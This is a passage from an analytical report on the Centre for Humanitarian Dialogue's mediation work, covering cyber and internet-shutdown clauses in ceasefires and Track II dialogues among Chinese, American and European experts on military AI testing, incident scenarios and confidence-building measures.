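HD doesn't report any use of the Middle East platform, the infrastructure framework or any other product of these talks in a real crisis. It says it was still developing crisis channels in Asia, the Middle East and Eurasia in 2025. HD keeps much of its work confidential, so some of these products may have been used without public disclosure, but the public evidence is limited to appointments, documents and an exercise.

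### Cyber clauses in peace agreements

The cyber dialogues are mostly meant for states that are not at war with each other. The UN department's 2024 practice note, written with HD and the Center for Security Studies at ETH Zurich, is for mediators in armed conflicts. The note drew on a workshop that ETH Zurich and the UN held in 2022 to discuss a paper on "cyber ceasefires" by Sean Kane and Govinda Clayton.

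The department advises mediators to separate cyber operations from internet shutdowns. A cyber operation is a break-in to an opponent's networks, usually by a state. In a shutdown, a government or other authority cuts off a network it already controls, most often during a civil war. Authorities imposed at least 74 shutdowns in conflict zones in nine countries in 2023. Shutdowns tend to last longer and are easier to attribute, and outside groups such as NetBlocks can follow internet traffic to see whether service has returned.

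Mediators can negotiate fairly specific promises about shutdowns. In the Tigray ceasefire, Ethiopia's government promised to restore essential services, and by early January 2023 the state telephone company said it had reconnected 27 towns and cities. In Myanmar's Rakhine state, a shutdown hindered the truce itself by making it hard for leaders of the Arakan Army, an ethnic armed group, to discuss the terms with their field commanders. But some governments regard shutdowns as a matter of national security and refuse to negotiate over them.

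The department recommends starting with small steps on cyber operations. The parties could acknowledge that the operations are happening, reaffirm the UN norms and name contacts. A ceasefire might later ban operations likely to kill civilians or disable essential services, and a peace agreement might require each side to remove malicious software from the other's networks. Removal would be hard to secure, because a party that removes its software admits to having put it there. The department expects that intelligence agencies may refuse to acknowledge their operations or attend the talks.

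It treats attribution much as HD and its partners treated punishment in social media agreements. Monitors should manage incidents and prevent escalation, even if they can't identify or penalise the culprit. This is sensible when both sides want the ceasefire to last. But a party looking for an excuse to leave can blame the other side for any unexplained failure, and the monitors will be unable to disprove the accusation.

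When the department published the note, no dedicated agreement restricted cyber operations or shutdowns in an armed conflict. The department's closest example from a war between states was a draft treaty that Russia and Ukraine discussed in spring 2022. The draft reportedly provided for emergency hotlines and exchanges of threat assessments, which might have suited cyber incidents, but they never signed it.

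## Dialogues on AI and security, and what they owe to the earlier work

HD's AI dialogues began with unofficial experts from China, the United States and a few other countries, and later included officials from dozens of states. Nearly all the dialogues deal with military systems and the danger that one side will mistake a machine's error for an attack.

### The draft code on military AI

HD finished its draft Code of Conduct for AI-enabled military systems in 2021, after two years of meetings in person and online. HD says the participants had backgrounds in the armed forces, diplomacy, intelligence, weapons design and law. Some had attended UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human input. HD wanted to know whether the countries with the most advanced technology could agree on limits before such systems became too common to restrict.

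The notice announcing the draft, the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's *Code of Conduct on AI-enabled military systems*, gives the purpose of the restrictions but doesn't list them. The experts agreed that considering such restrictions could make the systems safer and make escalation or their use in conflict less likely. The wording is cautious, because an expert can agree to consider a restriction and still reject it.

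The disagreements are easier to follow in DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024), which describes a series of unofficial talks. Around 2020, the participants were drafting shared definitions and a voluntary code for autonomous weapons. DefenseScoop doesn't name HD, but this was probably the same process. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, later described another paper, apparently from the same series, in almost the same words HD had used for its code.

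Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, said that the two sides talked past each other about autonomous weapons until they wrote their definitions down. The Chinese experts preferred broad principles, while the Americans wanted to test them on particular situations. They also argued about how much error was acceptable. One Chinese official suggested a safety level of 75%, which shocked the Americans, although the former US official who told the story thought it might have been a joke. These accounts all come from Americans, and Chinese participants may remember the talks differently.

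The Americans used simulations to make their case. In one, an algorithm failed and a weapon belonging to one of two invented countries, "Green-Land" and "Blue-Land", hit the other's plane and killed the pilot. The participants quickly saw that nobody would believe this explanation during a crisis. A government could make it credible only if it had already shown how it tested its weapons and could show afterwards what had gone wrong.

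The experts therefore turned to testing. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarises 22 practices that American, Chinese, Indian and European experts completed that December. They recommend testing a system in conditions close to those it will operate in and checking it again throughout its life. They also recommend that states publish parts of their testing process and consider common standards for investigating serious accidents. These proposals address the problem in the simulation much more directly than a general promise to use AI responsibly.

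HD has not named a government that adopted its draft code. Participants in the later talks had some access to officials. Before the 2024 meeting in Thailand, the American team discussed its plans with Pentagon policy and technology offices and intended to report back afterwards. One participant told DefenseScoop that AI would probably not have been on the agenda of the November 2023 summit between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping without Track II talks. Participants have an interest in believing this, and more than one such dialogue was under way.

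### The China-Europe dialogues

In 2024 HD began a separate series with Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) in Beijing. Chinese and European experts from universities, think tanks, international organisations and technology companies met for four rounds. They first sorted the risks into types and then worked through scenarios.

More than 30 scholars took part in the last round, in Munich on 12 February 2025, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Fourth Round of the China-Europe Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2025). One session covered the use of AI in current wars, including intelligence analysis and cyber operations. Another covered CBMs for the design, deployment and use of AI and for handling incidents. In a third, participants compared Chinese and European approaches to AI safety.

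Tsinghua CISS released the hosts' joint account, *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026), on 18 June, though it is dated April. It describes two scenarios. In the first, an AI decision support system, which analyses data and recommends options to commanders, mistakes a civilian vessel for a military one. The participants blamed automated decisions, gaps and biases in training data, and the lack of standard ways for agencies and countries to contact each other.

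These faults can build on one another. A system trained on little data about local fishing boats may label one as a naval vessel. An officer with two minutes to decide may accept the label, because people tend to trust machine output that appears certain, a habit known as automation bias. If the officer cannot reach the other country's coastguard, nothing corrects the error before a warship responds. Better training data would help prevent the mislabelling, but officers would still need a procedure for contacting the other side.

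The second scenario concerned AI-enabled weapons on land and who is accountable when they cause unintended harm. The participants separated standards for designing a system from policies for using it. The distinction is useful because a well-designed weapon can still do great harm if a commander uses it in a city it had not been tested for.

The experts wanted to introduce CBMs in stages. The two sides would first work on bias and reliability and learn about each other's approach to the technology. They would also exchange information about vulnerabilities and serious risks so they could respond to incidents in time. The summary doesn't name any contact points or set a threshold for reporting an incident, so it is closer to an agenda than an agreement. It recommends inviting defence and foreign policy representatives as observers, which suggests that the hosts wanted a stronger connection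 to policy. The Chinese side already had such a connection, since CISS does research for the foreign ministry and other ministries.

### Talks with officials

HD reached many more governments in 2024 through four regional forecasting exercises, in Singapore, Istanbul, Nairobi and Santiago. HD says officials from more than 50 countries took part. The exercises helped prepare the second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which South Korea hosted that year. HD gives only the exercises' attendance and locations, so it is hard to judge how much they influenced the summit.

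The Structured Dialogue on military AI and international security is smaller and more focused. HD brought together officials from "geopolitically diverse" states in 2024, probably for the dialogue's first meeting. The second was in Geneva in September 2025, with military and foreign ministry officials from 12 states in regions including the Gulf, Asia, Europe and Latin America. They discussed how AI decision support systems could lead to escalation.

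Unlike the experts in Munich, these officials could take ideas straight back to their ministries. But HD reports no joint text from the meeting. It also doesn't name the 12 states, so outsiders can't tell whether China or the United States took part. HD says the issues also fed into regional discussions, including the China-Europe dialogue. That dialogue is probably HD's wider China-Europe talks, which also cover nuclear risks, because the fourth AI round with Tsinghua had taken place seven months earlier.

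In 2025 HD also held what it calls the first bilateral expert dialogue between South Korea and Japan on governing military AI. Specialists in defence, law and technology discussed escalation risks and confidence-building measures. Both countries are American allies, so they have less reason to fear an attack from each other than China and the United States do. The talks may be more useful for agreeing on what to ask of their neighbours.

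### What prepared the ground

David Harland, HD's executive director, wrote in its report for 2025 that HD had "something of a headstart" in several fields, including cyber warfare and military AI. He did not claim that work in one had led to work in the other. The dates make such a link very unlikely for the earliest AI talks. The consultation on the code began around 2019, before HD had a digital programme, and DefenseScoop's sources remember an expert proposing AI as a topic around 2018. INHR, which hosts the full paper on testing, also traces its multilateral dialogue to 2018 in *Influence of AI technology and governance developments on the LAWS GGE* (2025), an invitation to an event at the UN in Geneva.

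HD's work in China better explains its access there. It started its first project in the country in 2008. Linda van der Horst, co-head of its China programme, helped open the Munich round, and her colleague Laura Lewis moderated the session on current wars. HD was also bringing Chinese and American experts together on maritime security, and in 2024 they discussed how unmanned naval vessels could cause unintended escalation. These experts already discuss collisions at sea, so the risk of an AI system misidentifying a ship is a natural next topic.

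HD's regional contacts may also explain the South Korea-Japan dialogue. In 2024 HD held three meetings on security in Northeast Asia and stayed in contact with both governments.

For comparison, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and CISS have held unofficial US-China talks on AI and national security since October 2019, according to Brookings (2025). HD's digital programme had no part in them. *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reports that two private organisations, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, provided funding. The experts in the talks agreed that humans must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi endorsed the same principle in November 2024, though this doesn't prove that the experts persuaded them.

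The Brookings experts also dealt with the problem of definitions by compiling parallel glossaries, one by each side, and comparing how their governments defined terms such as "autonomy" and "lethality". Neither side had to accept the other's wording, but each could see where a translation might mislead.

CISS was therefore willing to discuss military AI with a foreign partner years before its series with HD, so HD's digital work wasn't necessary for such access, though it could still have helped. Brookings could offer its Chinese partners well-connected former officials, including Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defence for policy. HD had to offer something else, which may have included technical knowledge.

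Most of the evidence that the digital programme contributed comes from later years. Neil Davison, the Digital Conflict team's senior adviser on AI and emerging technologies, moderated the AI safety session in Munich and co-moderated the one on CBMs. So the digital team helped run a dialogue to which the China programme had access. But Davison's role is specific to AI, and it doesn't show that staff moved over from social media or cyber work.

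The shared methods are weaker evidence, because HD's maritime work also uses scenarios and tries to produce CBMs, as its cyber and AI dialogues do. In 2022, a tabletop exercise in Delhi for coastguards and other maritime agencies from five countries led to draft guiding principles for the Bay of Bengal. CBMs are also older than cyber diplomacy, and *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop, draws on studies of nuclear arms control.

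Shared participants would be better evidence. The Structured Dialogue included officials from the Gulf, and HD already had 11 Middle Eastern countries in its cyber initiative, so some governments may belong to both, but HD does not publish either list of participants. The EU paid for much of the early social media work, and the governments that give HD core funding may have supported all three areas. Common funding would help explain how HD could afford the AI work, but not why Chinese experts or foreign ministries agreed to take part.

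The earlier digital work probably did not open the way to the AI talks with China. It is more likely to have helped from 2024 onwards, when HD needed a specialist team and wanted to involve governments outside its China network. The cyber work is the more plausible source of that help because, like the AI talks, it involves states that fear misreading each other. The social media agreements are mostly between parties or communities inside one country, although their subject overlaps with AI, since the China-Europe experts worried that deepfakes and disinformation could worsen a crisis.

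### What carries over from cyber to AI

A contact list is as useful after an AI accident as after a cyber attack, but the calls have different purposes. The victim of a cyber attack asks a suspected state to investigate or stop it, whereas after an AI accident the state that caused the harm has to persuade the victim that its weapon malfunctioned. The Green-Land simulation suggests that a telephone call alone won't do this. The caller also needs test records and an investigation that the other side can trust.

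Scenario exercises carry over more easily from the earlier work. They let officials discuss a failure without admitting that their own systems could fail in that way, and they quickly expose vague language. For example, two delegations that both support "human control" may find that one means approving every shot while the other means being able to switch the system off.

The idea of voluntary norms also carries over from the earlier cyber work to the AI dialogues, although states have no military AI equivalent of the 11 UN cyber norms. There are many proposals, and Sweijs and Romansky (2024) called the field a "crowded landscape" in *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain*. But UN members held their first exchange devoted to military AI only in June 2026, over three days in Geneva (Klare, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, 2026).

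Cyber diplomacy has no verification system that AI negotiators could adopt. Governments are no more willing to let inspectors examine their AI weapons than their networks. An inspection might also soon be out of date because, as CNAS notes, AI systems can change after deployment, and some learn while in use. One of the American participants also doubted that either China or the United States would let the other lead an investigation into a weapons accident. For now, negotiators can probably get no more than shared standards for investigations that each country runs itself.

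In a cyber crisis, a private company may own the damaged grid, whereas in an AI crisis it may have built the system that failed, and the ministry that bought the system may not know why. The China-Europe experts warned that corporate leadership in AI can weaken states' control over critical technology. UNIDIR's *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* therefore proposes voluntary guidelines for companies. HD's China-Europe talks included technology companies, but its description of the Structured Dialogue mentions only officials.

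During a crisis, software may recommend a strike before anyone can reach a contact person. The China-Europe experts suggested slowing AI-assisted decisions at critical stages to leave time for human judgement. This is sensible, but a commander who expects the other side to move at full speed will be reluctant to wait. The two sides would probably have to slow down together, and neither could easily check that the other had.

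The technology also changes faster than the talks progress. The draft code took two years, and the 22 testing practices took nearly as long. In the Brookings Institution's *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, a member of the Brookings delegation who had earlier worked in a UN expert group on cybersecurity, said that officials in Beijing now share the American complaint that AI is outpacing government. Rules about testing and contacts should last longer than rules about particular weapons, because they still apply when the software changes.

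### Civilian AI and the talks of 2026

HD says its AI programme covers civilian as well as military uses, but its description of the programme doesn't name a civilian project. The session on AI safety in Munich came closest to one. Xue Lan and Shen Weixing, both professors at Tsinghua, gave the opening presentations, and participants discussed how China and Europe could develop shared safety standards. Part of the discussion, though, was about how reliable AI systems are in international security.

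Other unofficial dialogues have covered dangers from civilian AI more fully. The group that met in Thailand planned to discuss the use of generative AI to develop chemical and biological weapons. Edelman named biological weapons and AI-assisted hacking by non-state groups as concerns that China and the United States share.

The China-Europe summary is HD's main public result on AI from 2026. Meanwhile, Donald Trump and Xi agreed to restart official US-China talks on AI. Ryan Hass, another member of the Brookings delegation, called the one official meeting under Biden "shambolic" because the two sides had arrived with different ideas of the agenda. A private mediator could help them agree on an agenda beforehand. HD was already carrying ideas between the two countries before their 2026 summits, though it says that work was about nuclear risks and doesn't mention AI.
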